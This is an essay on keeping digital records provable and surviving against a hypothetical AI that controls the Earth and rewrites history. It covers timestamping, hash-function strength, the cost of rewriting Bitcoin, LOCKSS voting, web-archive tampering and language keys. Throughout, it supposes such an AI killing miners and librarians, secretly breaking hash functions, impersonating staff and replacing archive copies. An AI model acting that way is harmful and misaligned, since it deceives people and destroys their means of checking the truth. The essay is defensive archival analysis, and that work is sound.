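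Quantum computers would help a forger more, because Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of tries. *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a mailing-list post, notes that the algorithm would cut a search of 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities to 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is still infeasible. A quantum computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. The same machine could find a second preimage for MD5 in about 600 years, and a million such machines could do it in seven months. An AI with very good quantum computers would therefore threaten MD5 timestamps but not SHA-256 timestamps.

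### Codebreaking by AI

An AI might find a mathematical shortcut that humans have missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years and that the US government was considering as a standard. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to halve HAWK's effective key length, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

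The model did less well against designs more like SHA-256. It sped up the best attack of its type on a weakened version of the cipher AES by 200 to 800 times, but that version has seven rounds instead of ten, and the attack is still impractical. It improved existing attacks on the hash function SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, expects this difference to last. HAWK rests on a clean mathematical problem, in which the model found a hidden symmetry. The designers of modern hash functions deliberately avoid such structure by mixing operations that do not fit together neatly, which leaves little to reason about. Aumasson adds that most attacks on such functions are variations on one technique that researchers have already explored thoroughly.

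Others are less confident. In a message Saarinen quotes, the cryptographer Cong Ling imagines a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem humans have designed. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier calls the results early but worth watching. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reports that by December, prominent people in cybersecurity and digital currencies were worried that such discoveries could undermine Bitcoin's encryption.

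Aumasson's argument about structure is a good reason to think the HAWK result will not carry over to SHA-256. The argument that researchers have already looked everywhere is weaker, since they had also studied AES for 25 years before the model found its improvement. Aumasson was also writing about language models, while an AI that ran the Earth might be far more capable and could work on the problem for centuries. SHA-256 will probably keep resisting second preimages, but this is not certain.

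Hashing a file with several functions takes little extra work and protects the proof if one of them is later broken. *timestamping through the Singularity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that rewrites all the evidence of the past, and recommends using as many different families of hash function as possible. Each function must hash the file itself, so that a forger has to match, for example, both the SHA-512 hash and the BLAKE3 hash of the original. If one function only hashes the output of the other, a forger needs to break just one of them.

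The post describes applying this to two pirate libraries with about 90 million journal articles and 7 million books. It timestamps their torrent files, which list the hashes of the pieces of each download. But torrent files use SHA-1 for the pieces, and OpenTimestamps reduces everything to SHA-256, so the stronger functions in between add little security. To change one book, a forger would have to find SHA-1 matches only for the pieces containing that book. This weakens the post's reassurance that a forger would need a hundred matches at once. It would be safer to hash the books themselves with two functions, build a separate tree with each, and publish both roots.

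### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* explains how to renew old timestamps. Suppose a library timestamps a file with SHA-256 in 2026, and cryptographers begin to doubt SHA-256 in 2040. The library uses a newer function to hash the file together with its old proof, then timestamps the result. If someone breaks SHA-256 in 2045, the old proof is still good evidence, because the new timestamp shows that it existed in 2040, when nobody could have faked it.

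Each time the library renews a timestamp, it has to timestamp the file again as well as the old proof. The old proof identifies the file only by its SHA-256 hash. Once SHA-256 is broken, a forger could attach a different file with the same hash, and a new timestamp on the proof alone would match both files. The library therefore has to read its entire collection again at each renewal. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing only the proof, a mistake they corrected the following year with Bayer.

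If the library waits until 2046, the new timestamp will show only that the file and proof existed in 2046, and by then a forger could have made both. Johnson describes the same danger for the public ledgers that hold the roots. Before a ledger becomes insecure, people have to timestamp all of it in a successor, and if there is ever a period without a secure ledger, every earlier timestamp in the chain becomes worthless.

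An AI in control of the Earth could easily cause such a gap, since there might be nobody left to restamp anything, or nobody the AI would allow to do it. The AI might also secretly break a hash function, so that people went on trusting it and renewed the timestamps on forged files along with those on genuine ones. Haber and Stornetta say that timestamps can stay valid indefinitely if the people who maintain them keep up with the best attacks, but those people could not keep up with attacks that only the AI knew about. Anyone making a record now should choose its hash functions on the assumption that nobody will renew the timestamps.

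## Publishing the fingerprint where it cannot be changed

An AI that could not forge a file to match a published hash might still be able to change the hash, so a timestamp is only as reliable as the place where the hash is published. For many years, people have published hashes in small advertisements in the New York Times and in the Bitcoin ledger. Changing the newspaper record would mean altering all the copies held in libraries, and changing the Bitcoin record would take enough computing to replace the ledger.

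### A number in the Sunday paper

Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, began selling timestamps in January 1995. Customers send it only a file's hash. Surety combines the hashes in Merkle trees and links each result to the one before. Each week it combines that week's results and publishes the root in the Sunday New York Times, according to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*. A notice from an experimental version had already appeared in 1991, Haber recalls in *Genesis of Blockchain*.

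Because of the links, each printed number depends on every request Surety had received up to then. Adding a false report to a week in March 2000 would change that week's number and all the later ones, about 1,250 by early 2024. To hide this, a forger would have to replace the page in every surviving copy of all those issues, including library copies. In an interview with Bailey (2024), *The Blockchain Was Invented For NFTs, Not Currency*, Stornetta compares the task to getting into every library in the world.

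When Bailey called the newspaper tamper-proof, Haber corrected him, saying it was only tamper-evident. Haber could scribble on his own copy, but anyone who doubted it could find another.

An AI confined to connected computers could change the scans in a newspaper database but not the printed copies. The law blog Letters Blogatory points out that a printed hash helps only people who go to a library and check it. An AI with machines all over the Earth could reach the libraries too, and would find it easier to burn the newspapers than to reprint them. It would probably miss some copies for a long time, since old newspapers also lie in attics and landfills. But it could also plant false copies, and anyone who found two versions of a page would have to work out which one was printed in 2000.

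It is unclear whether the notices still appear. They did in 2021, according to BSV Blockchain, and Bailey's interview of February 2024 shows the hash current at the time. Surety's undated *Our Technology* describes the weekly notice in the present tense. Even if the notices have stopped, a customer who has kept Surety's proof can still check it against one already printed in the newspaper, without the company's help. According to Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*, the company hashes each file with two different functions in case one fails.

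The larger limitation is that few people used the service. Most businesses were content without it, so the hashes in the Times probably cover little that would help an observer check a cover story. A library could still copy the method by buying its own advertisement.

### How Bitcoin dates a file

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing a batch of payments. A block begins with an 80-byte header that contains the root of a Merkle tree of the payments, the hash of the previous header, the approximate time, and a number that the block's maker can choose freely. OpenTimestamps puts the root of its own Merkle tree inside one of the payments, so the header depends on every file in that tree.

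A Bitcoin block is valid only if the hash of its header is below a target, so the hash has to start with many zeros. Nobody can predict a hash, so the people who make blocks, known as miners, keep changing the free number and hashing again until they succeed, a process called proof of work. In Todd's "Hello World!" example from 2015, the hash of the block's header starts with 17 zeros, which happens by chance about once in 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> tries. The successful miner earns newly created coins, currently worth nearly $190,000 per block. Every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

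Changing an old payment changes its block's header, so a forger has to redo that block's proof of work. The next block's header contains the old hash, so the forger has to redo the work for that block too, and for every later one. If two valid chains conflict, Bitcoin software accepts the one that took the most work. Honest miners keep extending their chain in the meantime, so the forger has to work faster than all of them together.

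Miners set the time in the header themselves, but the network rejects times that are far off. Todd expects the time to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough to show that a file existed before an AI took over, unless someone timestamped it just before the takeover.

Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) describes the largest collection anchored this way, 339 billion snapshots of webpages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had collected over 18 years. Common Crawl had already hashed the snapshots and stored the hashes in about 134 million groups, so the project only had to hash the groups, which took a few weeks, instead of reading more than ten petabytes of webpages. Anyone can now check a page in a few seconds.

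This fills much of the gap left by the Internet Archive's 2017 timestamp, which did not cover webpages. But it proves only that the snapshots, even the oldest, existed by September 26, 2026, and the last step of the check relies on SHA-1, a weaker hash function.

### The cost of rewriting Bitcoin

Suppose an attacker wants to replace the entire chain. Let W be the number of hashes that went into the honest chain so far, H the honest miners' speed, and k the attacker's speed as a multiple of H. After a time t, the honest chain contains W + Ht hashes of work and the attacker's chain contains kHt. The attacker catches up when these are equal:

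t = W ÷ ((k − 1)H)

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a speed of about 1.04 × 10<sup>21</sup> hashes a second from November 27, some 3,500 times the network's speed in 2015. A rough sum over all the blocks since 2009 puts W at 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> hashes. Recent mining machines use about 15 joules per trillion hashes, which gives these results:

| Attacker's speed (k) | Time to catch up | Power needed | Electricity used |
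|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 years | 31 gigawatts | 920 terawatt-hours |
| 10 | 4.5 months | 160 gigawatts | 510 terawatt-hours |
| 1,000 | 29 hours | 16,000 gigawatts | 460 terawatt-hours |

The slowest attacker uses the most electricity, because the honest miners have more time to add work that the attacker must match.

A state attacking at twice the network's speed would need twice as many mining machines as are running today and, for more than three years, nearly as much electricity as Britain uses. If the machines cost $15 for each trillion hashes a second and electricity costs five cents a kilowatt-hour, the attack would cost nearly $80 billion. A few states could afford that, but they could not keep the result secret, because the new chain would erase years of payments.

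An AI that ran the world's industry could rewrite the chain much more easily. Attacking at ten times the network's speed would take less than 5% of the world's electricity for a few months. Attacking at a thousand times its speed would take several times the world's supply with today's machines. But if the AI had killed or stopped the honest miners, nobody would be extending their chain, so it would have no reason to hurry. It could then redo all the work in 3.4 years on the machines that already exist, or in 340 years on one percent of them.

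Recent timestamps are easier to rewrite than old ones, because an attacker has to redo only the work done since then. More than 99% of Bitcoin's work came after the Internet Archive timestamp of 2017, so rewriting that timestamp would take nearly as much work as replacing the whole chain. Only ten weeks of work protect the Common Crawl timestamp so far. An attacker with ten times the honest miners' speed could redo that in about eight days.

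A mathematical shortcut would also do more damage to the Bitcoin ledger than to the timestamped files. Finding a second preimage takes about 10<sup>48</sup> times as many tries as rewriting all of Bitcoin, so a method that made hashing a million times faster would hardly help someone forge a file, but it would make rewriting the ledger trivial. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm at a billion steps a second would be no threat to the timestamped files, but it could find a valid Bitcoin block in roughly ten minutes, as fast as the entire network does now. Haber has warned that blockchains are not completely immutable, according to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*.

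### What an old copy can show

Bitcoin's users follow the chain with the most work because they have to agree on who owns which coins. An observer who wants to date a file does not need to follow that rule, because extra work makes a chain harder to produce without making it older.

Anyone who had saved the headers before the AI rewrote them could detect the change by comparing the two versions. All the headers so far come to about 78 megabytes, which would fit on a CD. Even the hash of one header would be enough to detect changes to that block or any before it, because the hash depends on all of them. A rewritten chain could not include a block with that hash unless the AI had found a second preimage.

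Some Bitcoin users already put other rules ahead of the amount of work, as a dispute this summer showed. One faction wanted to ban pictures, text and other non-financial data from the ledger for a year, and on August 8, 2026 its software began rejecting blocks that did not comply. Monitor's *Napad na Bitcoin hitro propadel* (2026) reports that 2.53% of the network's computing power supported the ban. The faction's chain gained two blocks in the first eight hours, while the main chain gained almost fifty.

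Dashjr's *Draft BIP* calls the majority's blocks invalid and describes how his faction switched to a different hash function so that the majority's machines could not mine its chain. The first block under the new function had to contain a New York Post headline from August 30, which proves that nobody made the block before then. The two chains share every block up to the split, so timestamps from before August 8 are valid on both. A historian could likewise reject any chain that lacks a particular old block, however much work the chain contains.

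### Which copy a newcomer should trust

The historian still has to get that old block's hash from somewhere. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the rival ledger Ethereum, described a similar problem in 2014. He was defending proof of stake, in which people deposit coins and then sign new blocks instead of spending electricity on them. Signing takes almost no electricity, so a group that once held most of the deposits could withdraw its coins, then use its old keys to sign an alternative history that starts years in the past.

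This would not fool people who had stayed connected, because their computers would already have the genuine blocks. But a newcomer would see two histories with valid signatures and could not choose between them by calculation. Buterin proposed that the newcomer get the hash of one recent block from a trusted source, such as a friend, and check everything else by calculation. He called this "weak subjectivity", since newcomers must take somebody's word, but only once and only for one short string.

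Newcomers to Bitcoin normally don't need a trusted hash, because they can compare the amount of computational work behind competing versions of the chain. Once an AI can do more of this work than everyone else combined, the comparison no longer shows which version is genuine, and newcomers need a trusted hash.

Buterin could assume that a newcomer would know someone honest. That might be true of human survivors whose parents had written down a block's hash, but visitors from elsewhere would probably hear about Bitcoin from the AI, if they heard about it at all. The visitors would need to find a hash that someone had put beyond the AI's reach before the AI existed.

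At least one such hash probably exists by accident. GitHub's Arctic film contains every public project that was active in February 2020, including Bitcoin's software, whose code includes the hash of a block from 2019. That hash covers all the earlier blocks, including the one with the Internet Archive's root. An AI with digging machines could destroy the film, but other archives could easily include a recent block's hash on purpose.

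### Six conditions and a dispute

The 2024 forum post that timestamped two pirate libraries lists six conditions for its method to work:

1. Someone keeps mining Bitcoin, with advanced technology, while superintelligence emerges.
2. The hashes of the torrent files survive in public.
3. The torrent files survive too.
4. Someone keeps the actual books or articles from at least one torrent, about 100 gigabytes.
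5. The hash functions remain mostly unbroken.
6. The timestamp proofs survive in public.

Four of the six conditions are about keeping files, a more ordinary problem than the post's subject suggests. A library that hashed its books directly could drop the third condition, because the torrent files serve only to link the books to the ledger.

The first condition looks shakier than it did in 2024. Mining difficulty, which measures how many tries a block takes, fell by a fifth between October 2025 and mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). It has since regained about two thirds of that. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that miners are redirecting their power to AI data centres, and that one miner, Hut 8, has signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion. Transaction fees recently added only 0.61%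 to what miners earn in new coins, and the number of new coins per block will halve again in about spring 2028. Unless bitcoin's price or the fees rise, fewer people will find mining worthwhile.

Continued mining matters mainly to people who rely on the most-work rule. According to the post, the existing chain should remain useful unless a rival's advantage in computing is absurdly large. But an observer with a trusted hash from 2026 could use the timestamps even if everyone stopped mining in 2027.

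Commenters on the post disagreed about whether any ledger could withstand the AI it describes. One argued that an AI able to rewrite all physical evidence, down to the microscopic level, could surely also outcompute the human miners. Or it could skip the mining and overwrite every copy of the ledger, since computers are physical objects too. One exception raised in the discussion was that if the AI's opponents had fled into space, they might keep mining near the Sun, where energy is plentiful, while the AI held the Earth.

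Another commenter replied that a timestamp is still credible evidence after such an attack, because the work on top of it would be hard to duplicate and any false history would need just as much.

This reply is convincing if the attacker is a state, or an AI that has only just begun to build power stations. It is weak against an AI that can easily use 460 terawatt-hours, since that AI could put as much work into its false history as went into the true one. The first commenter's point about physical copies is harder to answer, because an AI that changed every copy would leave nothing to compare. But the point holds only if the AI can reach every copy, since a single old block hash outside its reach would expose the forgery.

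### Anchoring in several unlike places

A root hash is only 32 bytes, so it is easy to anchor in several places. Todd designed OpenTimestamps so that a single proof could eventually lead to several notaries, such as Bitcoin, the similar currency Litecoin, and the logs that browsers use to check websites' certificates. This would help if one ledger failed or one company cheated. It would add less protection against an AI, because all these records are on connected computers, and an AI that could rewrite Bitcoin could presumably rewrite Litecoin too.

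Anchors that an AI would have to attack in different ways would help more. A library could put the same root in Bitcoin, in a newspaper advertisement, on one of Kunze's ceramic tablets and in a radio message to a nearby star. The AI would then need computing power to rewrite Bitcoin's ledger and machines in every library to alter the newspaper. It would have to dig in a salt mine to get to the tablet, and it could not reach the radio message at all. The advertisement could also include the latest Bitcoin block's hash, so that anyone with that day's newspaper could check the ledger.

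Spacecraft could also carry the root. Engraving 64 characters on a panel would add practically no weight, so even a mission with no room for a library could do it. The characters could also be large, and grooves a millimetre deep would take about a thousand times as long to wear away as the microscopic letters in the lunar libraries.

An engraved hash does not prove when it was made, so the observer would have to know that the AI had never reached that spacecraft and swapped the panel. A radio message has a reliable date but, unlike an engraving, survives only if a listener recorded it. If the engraving and the recording contain the same hash, the recording gives the date and the engraving shows that the listener recorded the hash correctly.

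Having more anchors also gives the AI more chances to create confusion, because it would not have to corrupt all of them. If it replaced the hash in the newspapers and the ledger but missed the one on the Moon, a majority vote among the three would favour the forgery. The observer would do better to trust the anchor that was hardest for the AI to reach. To identify that anchor, the observer would need to know something about what the AI could do and when.

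## Keeping many copies in many hands

A timestamp cannot help an observer if an AI has deleted every copy of the file. Librarians have long guarded against loss by acquiring many copies and keeping them far apart. A fire or a censor rarely reaches all of the copies, but an AI might.

### How many copies are enough

Suppose an AI searches for copies of a record and finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. It finds all n copies with probability p<sup>n</sup>, so the probability that at least one escapes is

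1 − p<sup>n</sup>

If there are 100 copies and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is about 99.4%. On average, five copies would be missed. 100 copies would be too few only if the search were almost perfect.

| Chance of finding each copy | Chance that at least one of 100 escapes | Copies needed for a 99% chance that one escapes |
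|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 99% | 63% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

Even the last figure is within reach of a small organization.

An AI that stayed in control could search again. If every search had an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, the chance that any of the 100 survived would drop to 22% after two searches and about 1% after three. Later searches would probably find a smaller share of the remaining copies, because those that escaped the first search are likely to be in places where that kind of search doesn't work.

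The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI finds each copy independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI gets a list of everyone who has a copy and can reach them all. The chance that at least one copy escapes is then at most 90%, however many copies there are. If the list is public and the AI can reach everyone on it, even a million copies give no protection. Library catalogues are such lists. WorldCat, for example, shows which of thousands of libraries hold a book.

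If copies are stored on systems that run the same software, a flaw that lets an AI into one lets it into all of them. Keeping servers on different continents protects the records from a local disaster such as an earthquake, but an AI that can break into connected computers could reach every server from anywhere. A few copies that an AI would have to find in different ways may be safer than thousands on the internet.

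### Libraries that check each other's copies

Libraries used to own printed journals. Now they mostly rent access to the publisher's online copy, which the publisher could lose or alter. LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a Stanford system that lets each library keep its own copy on a cheap computer and compare it with the copies at other libraries. About 50 libraries had been testing it since 1999 when Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, proposed a version meant to resist powerful attackers for decades. The libraries compare copies by holding polls:

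1. About every three months, a library's computer picks 20 others at random from those it has recently dealt with, and asks them to vote on one year of a journal.
2. Each voter hashes its copy together with a new random value, which prevents it from reusing an old answer, and returns the result.
3. The library compares the votes with its own copy. It needs at least ten valid votes. If no more than three disagree with its copy, it keeps the copy until the next poll.
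4. If no more than three agree, the library treats its copy as damaged, fetches a new one from a voter that disagreed, and counts again.
5. Any result in between sets off an alarm, and the staff have to contact other libraries and find out why the copies differ.

A close vote is suspicious because accidents rarely cause one. Failing disks damage each copy differently, so a damaged copy matches no others, and the library holding it loses its poll by a wide margin. Someone who wants readers to see a particular false version has to plant it in many libraries. Some polls will be close until the false version has an overwhelming majority.

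The system is also slow on purpose. A library replaces its copy only after losing a poll that it called itself, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power has to wait for the library to call one. Every voter must also do time-consuming calculations, so running thousands of fake libraries takes a lot of computing power.

Maniatis and colleagues tested the design in simulations with 1,000 libraries. The simulated attacker instantly takes over some libraries through a software flaw. For up to 20 years the captured libraries behave honestly, while the attacker gets more of its own machines onto the other libraries' contact lists. It then attacks for up to ten years, voting for the false version only in polls it is certain to win without raising an alarm.

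An attacker who started with 8% of the libraries needed more than 16 years of preparation, and then another year to corrupt a further 0.8% of the copies. An attacker who started with a third of the libraries raised a reader's chance of seeing a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5%. Maniatis and colleagues counted the damage as permanent once more than half of all copies were bad. With the strongest settings, permanent damage never happened when the attacker started with 34% of the libraries or less. With 35% to 40%, it happened in at most 12% of the runs.

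The 3.5% is in addition to the third of the libraries that the attacker already controlled and could use to show readers anything. A reader who picked a library at random would therefore have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing the false version. The honest libraries kept nearly all their copies intact, but a later observer might not know which ones had been honest.

### Where a capable AI would get through

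The simulations assume that the libraries run several independently written versions of the software, so a single flaw exposes only some of the libraries. An AI that was good at finding flaws could look for one in each version. If it succeeded, it could compromise all the libraries, leaving no uncompromised majority to resist it.

Some real networks are less varied. CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that uses the same technology, keeps a complete copy at each of 12 sites in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, according to its *Threats and Mitigations*. This protects it well against local disasters, and the network kept running while its Tokyo computer was down for an extended period after the Fukushima disaster. But all 12 computers automatically install security updates to the shared software within 24 hours. CLOCKSS acknowledges that the person who builds these updates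 could insert malicious code, and that people would discover it only after the damage was done. An AI that took over that person's computer might be able to corrupt all 12 copies within a day.

The speed limits restrain only an attacker who works through the polls. An AI that broke into a library's computer could overwrite the files directly. It could also work slowly through the polls, since it might have centuries, while the simulated attacker had 30 years.

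The alarms work only if people respond to them, so they wouldn't stop an AI that had already killed the librarians. Librarians would have reason to take an alarm seriously, because in simulations without an attacker the average library had a false alarm only about once in 120 years. But Maniatis and colleagues recognise that an attacker might deliberately set off alarms until people stopped believing them. An AI could also deceive the staff who investigated an alarm, for example by imitating a colleague's voice when they phoned another library.

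An AI might be able to ruin the copies just by stopping the libraries from repairing them. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) reports that under the 2003 design, about 50 hostile computers could have stopped 1,000 libraries from checking their copies, leaving ordinary decay to ruin them. In simulations of the paper's improved design, an attacker had to cut off communication among most of the libraries for months to do much harm. Few human attackers could do that, but an AI in control of the internet could do it indefinitely.

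The repairs could also destroy true copies. Once a large enough majority of libraries hold the false version, a library with a true copy will lose its poll and replace that copy with the false one. The AI would not need to alter the remaining true copies itself. A copy on a disconnected disk can't be replaced this way, though the disk may decay.

### The web's memory in a few archives

Many libraries hold the same journals, but much of the web's past survives mainly in the Internet Archive. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that it saves about a billion web addresses a day. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) cites a popularity ranking that places it 157th among all websites and the next most popular web archive 5,535th. When thousands of US government websites went offline in February 2025, people could still find some of the lost pages in the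 Internet Archive, including official advice on the bullying of LGBTQ children, according to TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025).

In October 2024, attackers flooded the Internet Archive with traffic and exposed the data of 31 million users. Visitors saw a pop-up mocking the site's security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Internet Archive Breached, 31 Million Records Exposed* (2024). Staff took the site down to strengthen it, and the Internet Archive (2024) said its stored data was safe. Later that month, an intruder emailed people who had contacted the Archive's support desk, complaining that staff had still not replaced many of the access keys exposed in the breach, according to Silicon Republic's *Internet Archive suffers yet another cyberattack*.

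These intruders wanted people to notice them, but someone rewriting history would try to go unnoticed. AI systems are already good at breaking into computer networks. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2026, they broke into simulated company networks that nobody was defending.

### Altering a page without breaking in

Attackers can sometimes change what an archive's readers see without breaking into the archive. A browser assembles an archived page from text, pictures and small programs, some of which may come from outside the archive or from a much later date.

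In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed how a 2011 Reuters news page appeared to everyone who opened it in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They bought an abandoned web domain that the page still relied on and used it to replace a headline and a picture with implausible ones. They did not break into any servers, and they reversed the change once they had shown that it worked.

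Lerner's dissertation, which contains a version of the study, measures how common such weaknesses were. Of 2,692 sites that had been among the 500 most popular at some point in 20 years, 73% had archived pages that an attacker could alter, or could have prepared to alter before the archive saved them. The figure was 80% for 7,000 sites sampled from the top million. In 38% of the first group and 65% of the second, an attacker could have taken control of an entire page without advance preparation. Lerner also checked archived pages cited in 991 legal documents and found 37 web domains whose pages an attacker could completely control.

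Only the owner of a domain that a page relied on could carry out these attacks, although some owners had many possible targets. Whoever controlled Google's analytics domain, for example, could have altered archived pages from 108 sites. After the researchers reported the problem, the Wayback Machine began blocking most outside content and showing readers the date of each part of a page.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether website owners could change the archived copies of their own pages. They set up test sites and had eight archives save them. In seven of the eight, including the Wayback Machine and Harvard's Perma.cc, they could change the archived copy after it was saved. In all eight, they could make the saved version differ from the live one from the start. In the paper's running example, a page calls a team the Red Dragons on the live web and the Blue Sharks in the archive.

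A reader would have seen an ordinary archived page, with nothing to suggest that its text was new. The traces are in the page's code, where even experts might miss them. A news site could use the method to withdraw a prediction that turned out wrong. It could also keep its pages out of the archives it couldn't manipulate, so readers would have to rely on the archives it could.

Archive.today was the only one of the eight archives that resisted later changes, because it keeps the final appearance of a page and discards the programs. Its copy of an online map therefore doesn't scroll, but this matters little for a record meant to check a cover story, where the text is much more important than the moving parts. The researchers contacted all eight archives in April 2025. Seven replied, and Perma.cc had issued fixes by the time the paper came out.

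David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, considers an altered display less serious than an altered file. In *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017), he observes that an archive can fix how it shows a page but cannot recover stored content once it is lost. An observer could avoid a false display by reading the stored files directly. This would not help if an AI controlled the archive's computers, because it could rewrite the files too.

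Rosenthal's comments below that post describe a dispute that separate archives helped to resolve. In 2018, the television host Joy-Ann Reid said that hackers had added offensive posts to the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Library of Congress and Archive.today also had the disputed posts. The Library of Congress had stored the Internet Archive's captures on a different system, and Archive.today had captured and stored the pages by its own methods. A hacker would have had to break into all three, which Rosenthal thought improbable. An AI that could break into almost any connected computer would be much more likely to manage it.

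### When forged copies outnumber the true one

If 999 of 1,000 copies of a newspaper's 2026 archive are identical, a LOCKSS poll treats the odd one as damaged. But the odd one may be the only copy that an AI failed to replace, since an AI can make digital copies very easily. Editors of ancient texts say that manuscripts should be weighed, not counted, because a hundred copies of one faulty manuscript are no better evidence than the manuscript itself.

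A timestamp helps the observer decide which copy to trust. If only the copy that differs from the other 999 leads to a root hash from before the AI existed, it is stronger evidence than all of them, and would be even if there were 999 million. The AI could try to hide the true copy among a billion different forgeries of a megabyte each, but once the observer had collected them, a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second could check them all in less than 12 days.

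The designers of LOCKSS had good reasons to rely on voting instead. Publishers did not digitally sign their journals, and checking signatures would have meant protecting secret keys for decades. Giuli and colleagues argue that a key might leak without warning, or that someone might break the signature scheme. A timestamp made only of hashes has no secret key to leak, but a forger who broke the hash function could still make a false file pass.

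Maniatis and colleagues also rejected storing hashes on write-once discs, which they considered at least as unreliable as ordinary disks. The published root could have the same problem, which is a reason to anchor it in several places. An observer without a trusted root can only count copies, and an AI that controls the Earth could make altered copies outnumber genuine ones. Anyone who keeps a file as a check against rewriting should therefore keep a copy of the root and the hashes that connect the file to it.

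### Disks in drawers

Giuli and colleagues thought that few libraries could afford to handle offline media and store them securely. Private individuals could do it more cheaply, because no single disk would have to be very secure if thousands of people each kept one. A two-terabyte disk holds about two million books. An AI that can only change connected computers can't alter a disk while it sits in a drawer, and there may be no list of the people who own one.

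Unattended disks would not last long. Suppose 10,000 people each stored one, and every year 5% of the remaining disks failed or were thrown away. About 59 would still work after 100 years, and probably none after 200. Many disks would fail at around the same age, so the last one might fail sooner. Human survivors or a rival AI could still use the disks within a few decades, but visitors who arrived centuries later could not. The owners could make the collection last longer by copying it to new disks every ten years, if they had a computer that the AI did not control.

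The owners could also reveal who they are by downloading or sharing the files. A website may log the internet address of everyone who downloads a collection, and file-sharing networks show the addresses of the people sharing a file. Someone could use either to list the holders and go after every copy, however many there were. People who passed disks to one another by hand would leave fewer records. Reading the disks would still carry a risk, since malicious software on a connected computer could alter or erase a disk as soon as someone plugged it in. An old computer that had never been online would be safer.

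An AI with machines all over the Earth could search every house. If it found 99.9% of the disks, about ten of the original 10,000 would escape the first search, and the observer would have to come across one of them before the AI searched again.

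## Whether an observer could read and believe the record

Even if a disk escaped every search, it would be useless to a finder who could not read it. Visitors from space or a new species on Earth would not know any human language. If the AI was still in control, it would probably offer to translate, but they could not check its translation against the original.

An AI that taught visitors English could mislead them without altering any files. It could tell them, for example, that "treaty" meant "ambush". The visitors would notice if they read enough documents in which that meaning made no sense, but they might read only what the AI recommended. An archive therefore needs to include its own guide to English.

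### Keys to human languages

The best-known key is the Rosetta Disk, which holds 13,000 microscopic pages on more than 1,500 languages. Each page is half a millimetre wide, and a finder needs a 650-power microscope to read it, according to the Rosetta Project. The pages describe each language's sounds and grammar and list its basic vocabulary. According to the project's *Interactive Disk*, the compilers also collected the first three chapters of Genesis in as many languages as possible so that a reader could compare the translations.

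Scholars used the original Rosetta Stone to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs because it repeated the text in Greek, which they could read. A human survivor who knew one of the disk's 1,500 languages could use it in the same way. A visitor who knew none of them could match a word in one language to a word in another without learning what either word referred to.

The Arch Mission Foundation's lunar libraries use pictures to make that connection. In the Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library*, Arch Mission co-founder Nova Spivack describes a "staircase of knowledge" that starts with a picture primer of basic concepts. The Rosetta pages then help the finder translate the instructions for reading the digital collections. The library lost with the Peregrine lander also included a dataset of 1.5 billion translations between words in 5,000 languages, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *The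 Lunar Library II*.

Pictures can teach a reader the words for "water" and "seven", but they are much worse at distinguishing a war from a police raid, or a confession from an accusation. An observer checking a cover story would need those distinctions. Even simple pictures can mislead. The Golden Record has sounds on one side and images on the other, and in Avaunt's *Bach to the Future*, Rebecca Orchard asks what would happen if a finder paired the picture of a daffodil with the roar of a chainsaw. She adds that aliens might hear the friendly greetings as an argument.

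### Tests on human readers

In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars broadcast a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis and her colleagues had written to seem alien. Three observatories recorded the signal 16 minutes later, and the project, A Sign in Space, invited the public to decode it. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the raw data. It was an 8-kilobyte image of white dots in five clusters.

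The volunteers then got stuck. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* reported that they were pursuing some 30 ideas for decoding the dots that summer. The organisers gave no hints, because real aliens would not be there to give any.

Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli decoded the message in June 2024, more than a year after the broadcast. Ken suspected that the dots were one state of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. According to the solver's account, *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, published by DePaulis, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids after 6,625 steps of a simple rule. The diagrams lasted for one step, about a tenth of a second.

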